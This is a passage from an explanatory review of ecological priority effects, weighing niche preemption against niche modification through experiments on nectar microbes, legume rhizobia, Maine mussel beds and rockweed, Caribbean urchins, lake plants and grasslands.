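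A species that adapted to a new patch could even lose its original one. When 10 percent of offspring moved between patches, so many of its poorly adapted offspring moved back that its competitor took over the original patch. Conditions also have to stay similar long enough for adaptation to help residents. In an earlier model by Nicolas Loeuille and Mathew Leibold, the environment kept changing, and species already suited to the new conditions usually displaced residents still adapting to the old ones.

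When Urban and De Meester wrote, no experiment had directly tested whether early arrival gives residents time to adapt and exclude others, but there was evidence for parts of the idea. In experimental ponds, for example, the genetic make-up of water fleas affected which other small animals could establish. Stanford University's *Evolutionary dynamics*, a summary of work by Fukami's group, reports that evolutionary priority effects are particularly strong when the immigrants are poorly adapted to the new habitat. This fits the model, since early arrivals then have the most to gain from extra time. The group also found that early immigrants can evolve to modify the habitat, so a resident that first preempts a niche may later modify it.

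### When evolution loosens a resident's hold

Evolution can also weaken priority effects if it leads competitors to use different resources. Zee and Fukami (2018), in *Priority effects are weakened by a short, but not long, history*, compared pairs of populations of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* that had evolved together with pairs that had evolved apart. Arrival order tended to matter less for pairs that had evolved together, and also for pairs whose traits complemented each other. These results are consistent with the early population leaving more of the resources that the later one needed.

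The difference appeared only after a relatively short shared history, not after a long one. Zee and Fukami's results therefore show that more time to evolve does not always make arrival order more important. The results do not contradict Urban and De Meester's model, because Zee and Fukami compared populations with different histories and did not test whether a resident adapts to a site before its competitor arrives.

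Latecomers can also adapt to the conditions a resident creates. Chappell, Dhami and colleagues (2022), in *Wide-ranging consequences of priority effects governed by an overarching factor*, found that nectar yeast that had evolved in acidic nectar suffered less from bacteria that arrived first. *Character displacement or priority effects* describes a model in which only the resident evolves. The direction of that evolution depends on when the second species arrives, and the resident either diverges from the latecomer and coexists with it or drives it extinct.

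Wittmann and Fukami ask how priority effects can persist across a region if the more common species keeps winning new patches. In their model, two species harm each other directly, for example with toxins, and each has a sensitive type and a resistant type. Resistance is a disadvantage for individuals that seldom meet the other species, so when one species becomes rare, resistance becomes less common in the other. The rare species can then win back some patches.

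Suppose each patch holds six individuals, and resistance lowers an individual's fitness (its expected contribution to the next generation) by 5 percent. Full exposure to the other species lowers fitness by 50 percent in sensitive individuals and 1 percent in resistant ones. A single resistant newcomer among five sensitive residents has a fitness of 0.94, while each resident has a fitness of 0.92, so the newcomer's species increases in the region. A sensitive newcomer would have a fitness of only 0.58, so the rare species' recovery depends on it still having some resistant members.

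The species that is more common in a patch can still tend to increase there, particularly if few individuals move between patches. In this model, evolution maintains priority effects across the region by making each species slightly easier to displace when it becomes too common. This mechanism works best in small patches. If each patch held 12 individuals, the same newcomer would harm each resident less. The residents' fitness (0.96) would then exceed the newcomer's (0.94), and an extremely rare species could no longer recover.

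## Can experiments tell the two mechanisms apart?

A latecomer may fail beside an established resident because it lacks a resource or because the resident has changed the local conditions. Both failures look the same, so ecologists have to change one possible cause at a time to tell them apart. Each way of doing this can mislead them.

### Putting the resource back

The most direct test of niche preemption is to replace what the resident used up. If the latecomer then grows as well as it would on untouched ground, a shortage was holding it back. If it still fails, the resident probably did something else to the site.

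The test works less well when a resident does both. Suppose a microbe's growth rate per hour is 0.5R/(1 + R) − 0.1 − T, where R is the resource level and T is the harm from a toxin. Fresh medium has an R of 4 and no toxin. The resident lowers R to 0.2 and leaves behind a toxin, either a weak one (T = 0.10) or a strong one (T = 0.35):

| What the researcher does to the used medium | Latecomer's growth, weak toxin | Latecomer's growth, strong toxin |
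|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.12 | −0.37 |
| Removes the toxin | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Replaces the resource | 0.20 | −0.05 |
| Does both | 0.30 | 0.30 |

With the weak toxin, the latecomer grows once the resource is replaced, but the toxin still reduces its growth by a third. A researcher who recorded only whether it grew would miss that effect. With the strong toxin, the latecomer fails to grow even when the resource is replaced. The researcher might then blame the toxin alone, although even without the toxin, the latecomer would have starved if the resource had not been replaced. To detect both causes, researchers need to run all four treatments and measure growth rates.

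A living resident complicates the test further, because it uses the added resource too. In *Priority Effects Favor Invasive Bidens frondosa*, a 2025 experiment with an invasive plant and its native relative *Bidens biternata*, added nitrogen reduced the invader's benefit from arriving first but increased the native's. The researchers suggest that the early natives grew larger on the extra nitrogen and shaded the invader more heavily. If so, although the fertiliser relieved the nitrogen shortage, the early natives preempted light instead. Anyone who expected added nitrogen to cancel preemption could then have mistaken the result for evidence against preemption.

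### Keeping the altered site, or copying the change

Another approach is to remove the resident and test the latecomer in the used medium or soil. This shows whether the resident has to be present to do harm, but it doesn't separate the two mechanisms, because used medium is short of nutrients and also contains whatever the resident released.

The result is more informative if the latecomer grows better in used medium than in fresh medium, because preemption cannot help it grow. *Deciphering the in vitro mucin-driven interaction dynamics*, a 2026 study of six gut bacteria, reports one such case. Every strain grew poorly in medium it had used itself, probably because nutrients had run low. Medium from five of the strains also inhibited other species, but medium from *Akkermansia muciniphila* helped all five others. *Akkermansia* must have added or altered something that they could use.

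Each strain grows poorly in its own used medium, which gives a baseline for judging its growth in the resident's. If a latecomer grows just as poorly in both media, a shortage of nutrients is a likely cause, although the two species might also produce the same harmful waste. If it grows much worse in the resident's medium, the resident may have released something toxic or used up a nutrient that the latecomer would have left.

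Researchers can also make the suspected change themselves, without the resident, for example by adding acid. If the latecomer suffers, the change is enough to harm it. The dose and timing have to match what the resident does, because a latecomer that meets strong acid on its first day might have survived if the acid had built up over a week. Researchers can test more directly whether the resident's effect depends on the change by preventing it while the resident is present, as Ratzke and Gore did when they added a buffer to their bacteria.

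Many field studies don't include such experiments and instead measure nutrients in the soil or in the latecomer's tissues. Low nitrogen in both is consistent with preemption, but a toxin that damages roots would also leave a plant short of nitrogen, and a resource can be scarce without limiting growth. These measurements are most convincing alongside an experiment that changes the supply of the resource.

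### Four yeasts in artificial nectar

Grainger and colleagues used one of these tests in their study of four nectar yeasts from the sticky monkeyflower, a Californian shrub that hummingbirds pollinate. The yeasts were *Metschnikowia gruessii*, *M. rancensis* and two strains of *M. reukaufii*, called "smooth" and "bumpy" after the look of their colonies. The researchers treated the two strains as separate species.

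Each yeast grew alone for two days in nine microlitres of artificial nectar. The researchers then added a small number of cells of another yeast and counted both two days later. They repeated this for all six pairs in six kinds of nectar, which combined two sugar concentrations (20 and 40 percent) with three levels of acidity (pH 3.2, 5.4 and 6.1). Every day they replaced two of the nine microlitres with fresh nectar to keep the latecomer from starving.

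From the counts, they calculated how sensitive each species was to its competitor:

S = (growth rate alone − growth rate when invading) / growth rate alone

A species with an S above 1 declines when it invades. Suppose two yeasts each grow at 2.0 per day alone, but when invading, one declines at 1.0 per day and the other at 0.2. Their S values are 1.5 and 1.1, so neither can invade. If the second yeast instead grew at 0.2 per day when invading, its S would be 0.9, and it would win regardless of which yeast arrived first.

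Grainger and colleagues left out four of the 36 combinations because one yeast could not grow in that nectar even alone. In 13 of the other 32, neither species could invade the other, and in 19 only one could. No pair could coexist. The results were statistically clear in only six of the 13 cases and eight of the 19, so the exact split is uncertain.

The yeasts also had a strict ranking, from highest to lowest: bumpy, smooth, *gruessii*, *rancensis*. A lower-ranked yeast never invaded a higher-ranked one in any nectar, but it could sometimes keep a higher-ranked one out if it arrived first. More than 90 percent of the combinations showed destabilisation, meaning that on average the two species harmed each other more than themselves. So in most of the 19 cases of one-way exclusion, being common helped the weaker yeast, but not enough to make up for its lower fitness.

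Priority effects were more likely in sugary nectar, because high sugar brought the yeasts closer in fitness without changing the destabilisation. In less acidic nectar, destabilisation was weaker and fitness differences also tended to be smaller, so the yeasts behaved more like equal competitors and the likelihood of priority effects did not change.

None of this shows how the first yeast excluded the second. Earlier work had suggested a shortage of amino acids, which are the yeasts' main source of nitrogen and are scarce in nectar. Grainger and colleagues therefore added amino acids at high concentration, but this reversed few of the priority effects. The resident populations were also stable or still growing when the latecomers arrived, which would be surprising if the residents had run out of food. A general shortage of amino acids therefore cannot explain most of the exclusion.

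The yeasts had only minor effects on the nectar's pH and sugar, which weakens the obvious alternative explanation that the resident had changed the nectar's chemistry. Grainger and colleagues suggest three other possibilities. Each yeast may use up whichever of the nectar's 22 amino acids its competitor needs most. Some yeasts produce toxins that kill competitors. Others release enzymes that break down sucrose, which helps their own kind.

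The first of these is preemption and the other two are niche modification, so the cause is still uncertain. The amino acid test is some evidence against the first, since a large dose of every amino acid should also relieve a shortage of one. Adding fresh nectar daily doesn't rule out toxins, because replacing two of the nine microlitres three times would leave about 47 percent of the original liquid, and the resident could keep producing toxin.

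### Bacteria that acidify nectar

In the same shrub, Chappell and colleagues found a much clearer case of niche modification. They first surveyed 1,152 flowers at 12 sites along about 200 kilometres of the California coast. Flowers with many bacteria rarely had many yeasts, and the combination was less common than it would have been if the two were distributed independently. Neither climate nor distance between plants explained the pattern. But the survey could not show that arrival order was responsible, because some flowers might have produced nectar that suited bacteria from the start.

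The team therefore used small plastic tubes of nectar as artificial flowers and introduced the yeast *M. reukaufii* and the bacterium *Acinetobacter nectaris* two days apart. After five days, about the lifetime of a real flower, each species had done badly when it arrived second. Tubes with more bacteria were also more acidic.

To find out whether the acid mattered, the team put yeast alone into nectar at pH 3. The yeast grew poorly if they started with few cells but not if they started with many. The same acidity did not affect the bacteria. So acid alone can hold back a small group of late-arriving yeast, while a large established population can tolerate it.

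The mechanism seems to differ when the yeast comes first. Chappell and colleagues think that early yeast uses up amino acids, which keeps the bacteria too scarce to make the nectar very acidic. If they are right, the bacteria exclude the yeast by modifying the niche, and the yeast excludes the bacteria by preempting it. An experiment would then have to test both orders of arrival to find both mechanisms.

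Field measurements fit this account. In 2022, the team measured pH in 576 flowers at two sites and found three clusters, around 7.8, 5.5 and 2.6. These were close to the values from earlier experiments with the shrub's own nectar, which were about 7.5 without microbes, 5.5 with yeast and 2.5 with bacteria. Older flowers and those that pollinators had visited tended to be more acidic, as expected if visitors bring the microbes.

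One test let yeast evolve in different kinds of nectar. For 60 days, the team moved yeast to fresh nectar three times a week. Four populations lived in normal nectar at pH 6, four in nectar acidified to pH 3 with hydrochloric acid, and four in nectar where bacteria had grown for five days before the team filtered them out. The yeast from both kinds of acidic nectar then resisted bacteria better than its ancestor or the yeast from normal nectar did.

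Yeast from the hydrochloric acid treatment had never been exposed to the bacteria or their products, yet it was at least as resistant as yeast that had lived in nectar the bacteria had already used. This is strong evidence that acidity is a large part of how the bacteria inhibit yeast. It is weaker evidence that acidity is the only factor, because nectar that bacteria have already fed on may support fewer yeast cells, which would slow the yeast's evolution. Several of the genetic changes that were most common in yeast from the acidic nectars were near genes for making amino acids, so a shortage of amino acids may also play a part.

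The acid also affects the plant. Chappell and colleagues offered wild hummingbirds artificial flowers, and the birds drank less nectar at pH 2 than at pH 7 when both were high in amino acids. The team found no effect in other years, when the acidic nectar had a pH of 3.2 and sugar also varied. The main result fits Fukami's prediction that niche modification can affect how an ecosystem works.

### What gene activity can add

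The activity of a latecomer's genes may show which resources it lacks. In *Transcriptional responses to priority effects in nectar yeast* (2025), a team again led by Chappell put 108 strains of *M. reukaufii* into nectar made to mimic the early arrival of *M. rancensis*, one of the yeasts Grainger's team had studied. They then measured changes in gene activity. Many of the genes that responded to the used nectar were involved in processing amino acids, which suggests that the first yeast had made amino acids scarce.

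*The Role of Phenotypic Plasticity and Within‐Environment Trait Variability*, a 2025 review, describes the used nectar as a simulation of niche preemption. That may be too simple, because used nectar lacks what the first yeast consumed but also contains whatever it released. The strains also had genetic differences that affected gene activity, and these were concentrated in genes for transporting amino acids and for resisting antifungal compounds. The differences in resistance genes would make sense if *M. rancensis* also poisons its competitors.

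Gene activity also doesn't show whether a yeast will lose the competition, because a cell might respond to scarce amino acids by adjusting and still grow well. Extra amino acids seldom reversed the priority effects in Grainger and colleagues' experiment, which is a reason for caution. To connect the two findings, researchers could add amino acids to the used nectar and check whether gene activity and growth both return to normal.

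### Late invaders and nitrogen

Wei and colleagues concluded that preemption was the main reason the invader *Chromolaena odorata* grew so poorly when they planted it after native species. They concluded this because the invader had a smaller share of the biomass in plots where the natives had grown larger, late plants without fertiliser had the lowest leaf nitrogen and chlorophyll, and added nitrogen helped late plants a great deal. They also considered toxins. Earlier work had shown that the native species could tolerate extracts from the invader's leaves.

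The biomass pattern is weak evidence, because the invader's share is its weight divided by the weight of all the plants. If the invader weighs 100 grams in each of two plots, and the natives weigh 100 grams in one and 300 in the other, its share is 50 percent in the first and 25 percent in the second, although it grew equally well in both. The toxin result suggests that the invader doesn't poison the natives, but the question was whether the established natives had poisoned the invader, which Wei and colleagues acknowledge they did not test.

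The leaf measurements give mixed support. Chlorophyll varied significantly with arrival order, but nitrogen content did not. The late plants had clearly less leaf nitrogen than fertilised plants, but this shows that fertiliser raised leaf nitrogen, not that the natives had lowered it.

The response to fertiliser is the best evidence. Fertiliser raised the biomass of late invaders by 274 to 397 percent. Invaders planted at the same time as the natives gained 108 percent in the plots where they were most numerous and 117 percent where they were fewest. However, the statistical analysis found that the effect of nitrogen depended on arrival order for the invader's share of the plot and for leaf chlorophyll, but not for biomass. The late plants also got their first dose 19 days after planting and the others after 40 days, so the treatments differed in more than arrival order.

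Preemption is still the most likely explanation, because the plots were so short of nitrogen. But fertilised latecomers were much lighter than fertilised plants that had started with the natives, so the natives had probably taken more than nitrogen. Shade, which is also a form of preemption, could account for some of the remaining difference.

### When the site is another organism

The two mechanisms are harder to separate when the site is a living host. Rhizobia, the nitrogen-fixing bacteria in legumes, live in small root swellings called nodules. In *Priority effects alter interaction outcomes in a legume–rhizobium mutualism*, Boyle, Simonsen and colleagues (2021) gave black medick, a small clover-like plant, two strains of rhizobia two weeks apart. One strain fixes nitrogen well, while the other forms nodules but supplies no nitrogen. The team grew 270 plants in pots of sand set into a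 field in Ontario, with 30 plants in each combination of early and late treatments.

The good strain forms pink nodules and the useless strain forms white ones, so the team could work out each strain's share by color. When the good strain came first, 83.0 percent of the nodules were pink, compared with 57.6 percent when it came second. The plants that got the good strain first also grew larger, and fewer of them died (about 17 percent, against 40 percent).

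The total number of nodules did not differ significantly between the two orders. Boyle and colleagues take this as a sign of preemption, in which the root has a limited number of places for nodules and the first strain fills more of them. But the first strain might also have changed the plant, for example by supplying nitrogen, and so affected which nodules the plant formed later. They conclude that the two mechanisms are "not easily distinguishable" in their experiment and that both could be at work.

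Legumes limit how many nodules they form across their whole root system. In 1984, Kosslak and Bohlool found that adding rhizobia to one side of a soybean's divided roots suppressed nodules on the other side. Early rhizobia can therefore keep later ones out of roots that the early ones have never touched. Ecologists could call this preemption, because the early strain has used up part of a fixed allowance of nodules, or modification, because it has changed how the plant responds to bacteria. More data would not settle which is right, since both descriptions fit the same events.

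A 2026 study of honeybees, *Priority effects drive strain-level community composition of honeybee gut microbiota*, tested the effect of leaving out the resident most like the latecomer. The researchers used 12 species of gut bacteria, with two strains of each. They gave bees one set of strains first and added the other set on day three. If preemption is strongest between close relatives, a late strain should do better when the early strain of its own species is missing.

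They tested this with three of the species and found that the resident strain of the same species accounted for only part of the priority effect. The rest must have come from other species, which may have used some of the same food or places in the gut (preemption between less similar species) or may have changed the gut. A resource or chemical test would be needed to tell these possibilities apart.

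### Is the division sound?

In his 2015 review, Fukami himself called the division between preemption and modification artificial because it depends on how ecologists group species. If they define the groups more broadly, some cases of modification between groups become preemption within a single group.

The nectar yeasts show how this could happen. Suppose one yeast depends mostly on the amino acid proline and another mostly on glycine, and the first also removes a lot of glycine. The same experiment could then fit either mechanism, depending on how resources are counted. If amino acids count as one resource, the yeasts have similar needs and the first preempts the second's niche. If each amino acid counts separately, their needs overlap little, and the first modifies the second's niche by removing glycine, which matters mainly to the second.

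The word "modification" is also broad. *Spatial structure* points out that almost anything an organism does can be interpreted as niche construction, a near-synonym of niche modification. A grass that takes up nitrogen, for example, has changed the soil. The division between preemption and modification works only if ecologists agree to treat the use of a shared resource separately from every other change.

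Some researchers avoid the problem by measuring effects instead of mechanisms. *Priority effects can be explained by competitive traits* tested every pair among 15 grassland plants for ten weeks, measuring how strongly each species suppressed its neighbours and how well it tolerated suppression. These measurements can help predict which pairs will have strong priority effects, whatever the cause. But they don't show whether fertiliser, lime or a change of soil would let a latecomer in, which is the practical reason to identify the mechanism.

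Knowing the cause also helped in the nectar work, where Chappell and colleagues identified acid and could therefore correctly predict which yeasts would resist the bacteria.

### Numbers or traits?

Zou and Rudolf propose sorting priority effects by whether a head start works through numbers (frequency-dependent) or through the strength of each individual's effect (trait-dependent). They model trait-dependent effects in species with yearly generations, where species 1 changes from one year to the next by a factor of:

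λ₁ / (1 + a₁₁N₁ + f₁₂N₂)

Here λ₁ is the factor by which species 1 multiplies without crowding, and a₁₁ is its effect on itself. The effect of species 2 on species 1, f₁₂, depends on how much earlier one species emerges than the other within the year. The equation for species 2 has the same form. If f₁₂ and f₂₁ do not depend on this timing, only frequency-dependent effects remain.

Suppose λ is 2 and self-limitation is 1 for both species, so either levels off at a density of 1 when alone. A rare latecomer then multiplies each year by 2/(1 + f), where f is the resident's effect on it:

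| When they emerge each year | Effect of 2 on 1 | Effect of 1 on 2 | Species 1 when rare | Species 2 when rare | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same day | 1.2 | 1.2 | × 0.91 | × 0.91 | The first to establish keeps the site |
| Species 2 earlier | 1.6 | 0.8 | × 0.77 | × 1.11 | Species 2 wins in either order |

In the second row, species 1 would lose the site even after holding it for decades, because species 2 gets an advantage from its early start every spring. If species 2 later lost that early start, the values would return to those in the first row, and whichever species was then more common would win.

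Trait-dependent effects can also occur between species that coexist. Suppose each species has a competitive effect of 0.7 on the other when they emerge together. Each then settles at a density of 0.59. If earlier emergence by species 2 raises its effect on species 1 to 0.9 and lowers the reverse effect to 0.5, species 1 falls to 0.18 and species 2 rises to 0.91. Neither disappears, so an ecologist who counted only exclusion would miss the change.

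Zou and Rudolf ran two versions of their simulation of species that compete for food and emerge anew each year. In the version already described, whichever species emerged first in a year fed faster, so a lead of several years did not always protect a species. In the other version, each species fed at a fixed rate, and the one that had established several years earlier won regardless of which emerged first within the year.

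In Fukami's classification, both versions are niche preemption, since the consumers affect each other only by using resources. Zou and Rudolf would call the version with fixed feeding rates frequency-dependent and the other a mixture. Their examples from nature also cut across the older division:

| | Through numbers | Through individual effects |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | A bacterial strain dominates a *Hydra*, a small freshwater animal, because it started out more abundant | A reef fish that holds a nesting site drives off later fish |
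| Modification | Nectar bacteria multiply and make the nectar still more acidic | Early nectar bacteria slow the growth of each late yeast cell |

The nectar bacteria appear twice because the two kinds of effect work over different periods. Within a few days, a late yeast cell grows more slowly than an early one would have. Over more generations, a larger bacterial population makes more acid, which gives the bacteria a further advantage. Zou and Rudolf describe the acid as promoting bacterial growth, but in the experiments by Chappell and colleagues, acidity did not affect that growth. The acid would still favor the bacteria as long as it harms the yeast more.

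This example also shows a weakness in the newer scheme: an effect's category can depend on what the model includes, much as Fukami's division depends on how ecologists group species. The late yeast has the same inherited traits as early yeast and grows more slowly only because the nectar is more acidic. In a model that tracked pH as well as numbers, the yeast's response to acid could stay constant, and the effect classed as trait-dependent would come from the bacteria's numbers and the acid they had made.

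The categories can also produce one another. *Consequences of phenological shifts*, a 2026 experiment, varied how many generations two species went through in a season after arriving at different times. Earlier models had predicted that differences in size or life stage would matter less as generations overlapped, but the experiment found priority effects on the strength of competition regardless of the number of generations. After a single generation, each species limited the other much more than itself, which indicates positive frequency dependence. A head start too short for reproduction was therefore accompanied by conditions in which the more numerous species wins.

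Zou and Rudolf recommend varying both numbers and timing in the same experiment to separate their effects. Researchers would introduce the latecomer after several delays and, for each delay, start the two species at several ratios. If only the ratio matters, the effect is frequency-dependent. If the delay changes the strength of competition even at the same ratio, the effects of individuals on each other have changed too. In the first case, restoration managers might need to remove residents or add many more of the species they want. In the second, they might do better to sow that species earlier in the season.

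Zou and Rudolf acknowledge that such an experiment cannot reveal the biological cause. A plant that suffers more with each week of delay might be short of nitrogen, shaded or poisoned. To find out which, researchers would still have to replace the nitrogen, remove the shade or reproduce the toxin, as in the older tests.

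## How long have first arrivals held their ground?

In 1974 the marine ecologist John Sutherland described how fouling organisms, the animals that coat ship hulls and pilings, formed communities on plates hanging in the sea. Adults that already covered a plate could stop later larvae from settling, so each plate's community depended on which larvae were in the water when space was free. Sutherland argued that one habitat could therefore hold more than one stable community.

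Joseph Connell and Wayne Sousa rejected this and the other published examples in their 1983 review. Knowlton (2004) summarises their objections in *Multiple "stable" states and the conservation of marine ecosystems*. Some studies had compared places with different physical conditions, and others had not run long enough to show stability. In the rest, the difference lasted only as long as people kept disturbing the site.

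The debate that followed produced a clearer standard of proof. The different communities must occur under the same external conditions. Differences the organisms create do not count against a case, as Peterson had argued for ghost shrimp. Each community must also outlive its founders. Early researchers asked for at least one complete turnover of individuals, and Knowlton asks for several generations. Finally, the difference between communities must persist after its original cause has stopped.

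The communities on Sutherland's plates do not meet this standard. The first settlers preempted the space while they lived, but nothing kept a community in place after they died, so it was stable for only one generation.

One example from kelp forests doesn't show that bare ground can persist on its own, because the otter hunting that caused it never stopped. Sea urchins can graze a forest down to bare rock, but sea otters eat urchins. The bare ground that ecologists described in 1978 persisted only where people hunted the otters.

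Ecologists disagree about the evidence partly because they use the term "alternative stable states" in two ways, as Beisner points out. Some hold the environment fixed and ask whether different communities can persist in it. Others ask how a community responds when the environment changes, for example when a lake receives more nutrients. A lake could count as having alternative stable states in both senses if it stays murky after the extra nutrients have gone, but not if it clears up at once.

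According to Knowlton, nobody had rigorously confirmed a single marine example by 2004, but such cases are not necessarily rare. Two stable communities may look so alike that ecologists attribute the difference to ordinary disturbance. One may develop so much more easily that the other seldom appears, or conditions may suit both only in a narrow strip of habitat.

Few experiments run long enough to show how long first arrivals hold their ground. In Zou and Rudolf's count of 268 experiments, most of those that covered more than five generations used fast-breeding species. Land plants were the most common subject, with 79 experiments, but only 11 of these ran that long. Also, 46 of the 268 compared different starting mixtures or lengths of natural colonisation rather than controlling when species arrived. The evidence for long-lived species therefore comes mainly from a handful of field studies.

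### Mussels and rockweed in Maine

On sheltered shores in the Gulf of Maine, mussel beds grow next to stands of brown seaweeds called rockweeds. The most common are knotted wrack (*Ascophyllum nodosum*), whose stands can probably last for hundreds of years, and the shorter-lived bladder wrack (*Fucus vesiculosus*). In some winters, ice scrapes patches of rock bare. *Experimental confirmation of multiple community states in a marine ecosystem* (Petraitis, Methratta and colleagues, 2009) tested whether one such scraping could turn a rockweed stand into a mussel bed.

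Researchers worked at 12 sites in four bays on Swan's Island. In the summer of 1996 they scraped four circles at each site, 1, 2, 4 and 8 metres across, in stands of knotted wrack, and left a fifth plot untouched. They scraped the circles again in February 1997 to imitate winter ice, then let whatever arrived grow there. They left the plots uncaged, so animals that eat mussels could reach them.

In 2005 they compared the plots with 52 established stands and beds spread over 186 kilometres of coast, and gave each plot the label of the type it most resembled:

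| Plots | Knotted wrack, alone or mixed with bladder wrack | Bladder wrack | Mussel bed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched, or cleared 1 metre across | 20 | 2 | 1 |
| Cleared 2 to 8 metres across | 1 | 19 | 12 |

Most of the small clearings went back to what they had been, while all but one of the large ones became something else. The method used to label them misclassified two of 18 established bladder wrack stands as mussel beds, so a few of the 12 may be mislabeled too.

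Petraitis and colleagues explain the result as a race between rockweed and mussels to become dense first. Knotted wrack spreads only a few metres, so it is slow to reach the middle of a large clearing, where barnacles, mussels and bladder wrack all settle well. A dense rockweed canopy blocks mussel larvae and shelters the predators that eat young mussels. If mussels become dense first, they resist those predators and cover the rock with waste on which young rockweed cannot establish.

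If so, mussels and rockweed each occupy space and change the site in their own favour, which would combine preemption and modification. But the experiment did not test either mechanism or control which species reached a clearing first, so the roles of both mechanisms and of arrival order are inferred. The evidence that mussel waste keeps out rockweed comes from the team's unpublished data.

All 12 mussel beds formed in the two north-facing bays, and 14 of the 19 bladder wrack stands formed in the two south-facing ones. The bays may differ physically, in which case the external conditions were not the same. The team had found no consistent differences between the bays in predators or mussel settlement. But bladder wrack covered 14.7 percent of the surrounding shore in the south-facing bays and only 2.9 percent in the north-facing ones, so it may simply have had more parents near the south-facing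 clearings.

The evidence that the new communities are stable is weaker than the evidence that they diverged. Petraitis and colleagues point out that many of the organisms had been replaced several times by 2005. But the species lived for 5.5 years on average, so nine years covers fewer than two average lifespans, and a mussel bed can last for decades. The beds were also still forming. In 2005 only four of the 12 had mussels on more than 40 percent of the rock.

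Severe ice in the winter of 2002–2003 was an unplanned test of the rockweeds. Bladder wrack in the large clearings lost 5.7 percent of its cover and gained 11.4 percent the following year. Knotted wrack in uncleared areas lost 22.8 percent and regained 8.6 percent the following year. Both seem to recover from moderate damage. The young mussel beds had no comparable test.

Mark Bertness and colleagues disputed the idea that early arrival determines which species holds a site. On Maine's open coast and in its tidal rivers, they found mussels where water moved fast and knotted wrack where it moved slowly, which suggests that physical conditions determine which species dominates. Both views could be right if, as Knowlton suggests, the sheltered bays have intermediate flow, where either community can persist once it is established.

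On other shores too, history matters in the middle of an environmental gradient, while the environment determines what lives at the ends. In southern California, chitons (flat grazing molluscs) hold the higher part of some rocky shores and a turf of seaweed holds the lower part. Where the shore is steep, the zone in which either can live is very narrow. Where it slopes gently, the two form a patchwork, perhaps because sediment collects in the turf and keeps the chitons from grazing it. On tidal flats, diatoms (single-celled algae) release a slime that binds the surface and reduces erosion. This seems to determine whether they persist at intermediate flow, but not at low or high flow.

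The stands of knotted wrack on Swan's Island may have lasted a very long time without being stable. The common periwinkle, a grazing snail from Europe, reached the Gulf of Maine in about 1858. Where it is present, far fewer than one in a thousand young knotted wrack plants survive their first year. Old plants are common and young ones rare, so Petraitis and colleagues suspect that the stands are left over from before the snail arrived. If they are right, the plants have kept other species off the rock for well over a century, mainly because the old plants have survived.

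External conditions have since changed. Petraitis and Dudgeon (2020), in *Declines over the last two decades of five intertidal invertebrate species*, counted young mussels in the untouched plots on the same island until 2018. The number that settled fell by 15.7 percent a year, or about 97 percent over 20 years. The decline followed warming of the water in August, when mussel larvae are drifting. Mussel beds have disappeared from many shores in the region, and other researchers blame a predatory crab. If rockweed replaces the remaining beds on Swan's Island, this will not show that it could have displaced them in the conditions of 1996.

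### Reefs that do not recover

In the early 1980s, disease killed more than 95 percent of the long-spined sea urchins (*Diadema antillarum*) across most of the Caribbean. Seaweed spread over reefs that the urchins had grazed, and established seaweed can stop young urchins from settling. The urchins showed little sign of recovery for nearly two decades. This was surprising, because an urchin can release a million eggs a month, the disease had mostly not returned, and one of the urchin's competitors helps young urchins establish.

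Knowlton considers two explanations. The urchins may have been stuck in a second stable state, perhaps through an Allee effect, since eggs released into open water go unfertilised when adults are far apart. But a simple Allee effect should have led to either extinction or steady growth, and neither happened. Alternatively, the urchins may have been recovering all along, too slowly at first for anyone to measure. By 2001 they were returning in some places, which fits the second explanation, although a lucky year for young urchins could also have moved them out of a stable state.

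The seaweed's effect on young urchins would slow their return whether the exclusion was lasting or temporary, so evidence of this feedback can't show that the exclusion will last. Knowlton doubts that ecologists will ever have enough data to settle the urchin case, and argues that for conservation the slow recovery may matter more than whether the seaweed-dominated state would last forever.

The size of the cleared area can matter on reefs, as it did in Maine. After a ship ran aground on the Great Barrier Reef, an alga that fish find unpalatable took over the damaged area for a long time. Fish avoid some seaweeds once the plants are large enough to recognise, so a big enough wreck might clear more ground than the fish can graze while the seaweed is still young. The alga would then hold the site through its defences as well as by occupying space, but the accident had no experimental control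 to separate the two effects.

Marcus Island has one of the longer records among the marine cases. Whelks there killed the lobsters that researchers released, and direct killing doesn't fit well as either preemption or modification.

### Floating and submerged lake plants

In lakes and ditches, mats of floating plants such as duckweed can persist for years where submerged plants might also live. Marten Scheffer and colleagues argued in 2003 that either kind of plant can keep out the other. Floating plants shade the plants below. Submerged plants can take up nutrients from the water until too little is left for the floating ones, which have no roots in the sediment.

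Scheffer and colleagues supported this with a model, field data and experiments in which they grew a duckweed and a submerged waterweed together in tanks. The winner depended on how much of each plant they started with. Because duckweed multiplies within days, even a short experiment covers several generations, an advantage over experiments on trees or perennial grasses. But like many such studies, the experiments varied starting amounts, not arrival times.

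Both plants appear to exclude each other mainly by preemption, the floating plant by taking light and the submerged plant by taking nutrients. This resembles the two-resource models in which each species uses up what its rival needs most. Floating mats also leave the water below short of oxygen, so the field cases probably involve some niche modification. The evidence for preemption is more direct for the tanks than for whole lakes.

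Floating plants can invade more easily in water richer in nutrients, because submerged plants cannot reduce the nutrients enough to hold back the floating mat. The model predicts that one thorough harvest of the floating plants could let submerged plants take over permanently at moderate nutrient levels, but that the mat would grow back at high levels. A single harvest followed by years of monitoring would therefore be a good test of lasting exclusion, because it removes the floating plants once and then leaves external conditions alone.

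### Grasslands with different histories

Fukami and three colleagues published a nine-year grassland experiment in 2005, run on abandoned farmland in the Netherlands. They gave plots different starting mixtures of plants, then let other species colonise them naturally. The plots kept different species, but the plants' traits converged.

The researchers concluded that neither a shortage of seeds nor equal competitive ability among species could explain the result by itself. They took the result as evidence of priority effects between similar species, but it is only an inference that preemption caused these effects. Nine years may also be too short for a complete turnover, because some perennial grassland plants live for decades.

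Results from other grasslands and wetlands are mixed. Helsen and colleagues cite two grassland experiments with signs of priority effects after four to five years. In one of them, however, plots sown with different mixtures had converged after four years to nearly the same number of species and nearly the same balance of grasses, legumes and other plants. In vernal pools, which fill for only part of the year, priority effects had disappeared after seven years.

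Helsen and colleagues instead removed established plants to see what would replace them. They used four grasslands on the French-Belgian border, where managers had cleared trees and scrub in 2007. In July 2010 they marked out 48 plots, each five metres square. They killed all the grasses, sedges and rushes in a third of the plots, killed all the legumes in another third, and left the remaining third untreated. They applied small amounts of weedkiller to the target plants only. They followed the plots until 2013.

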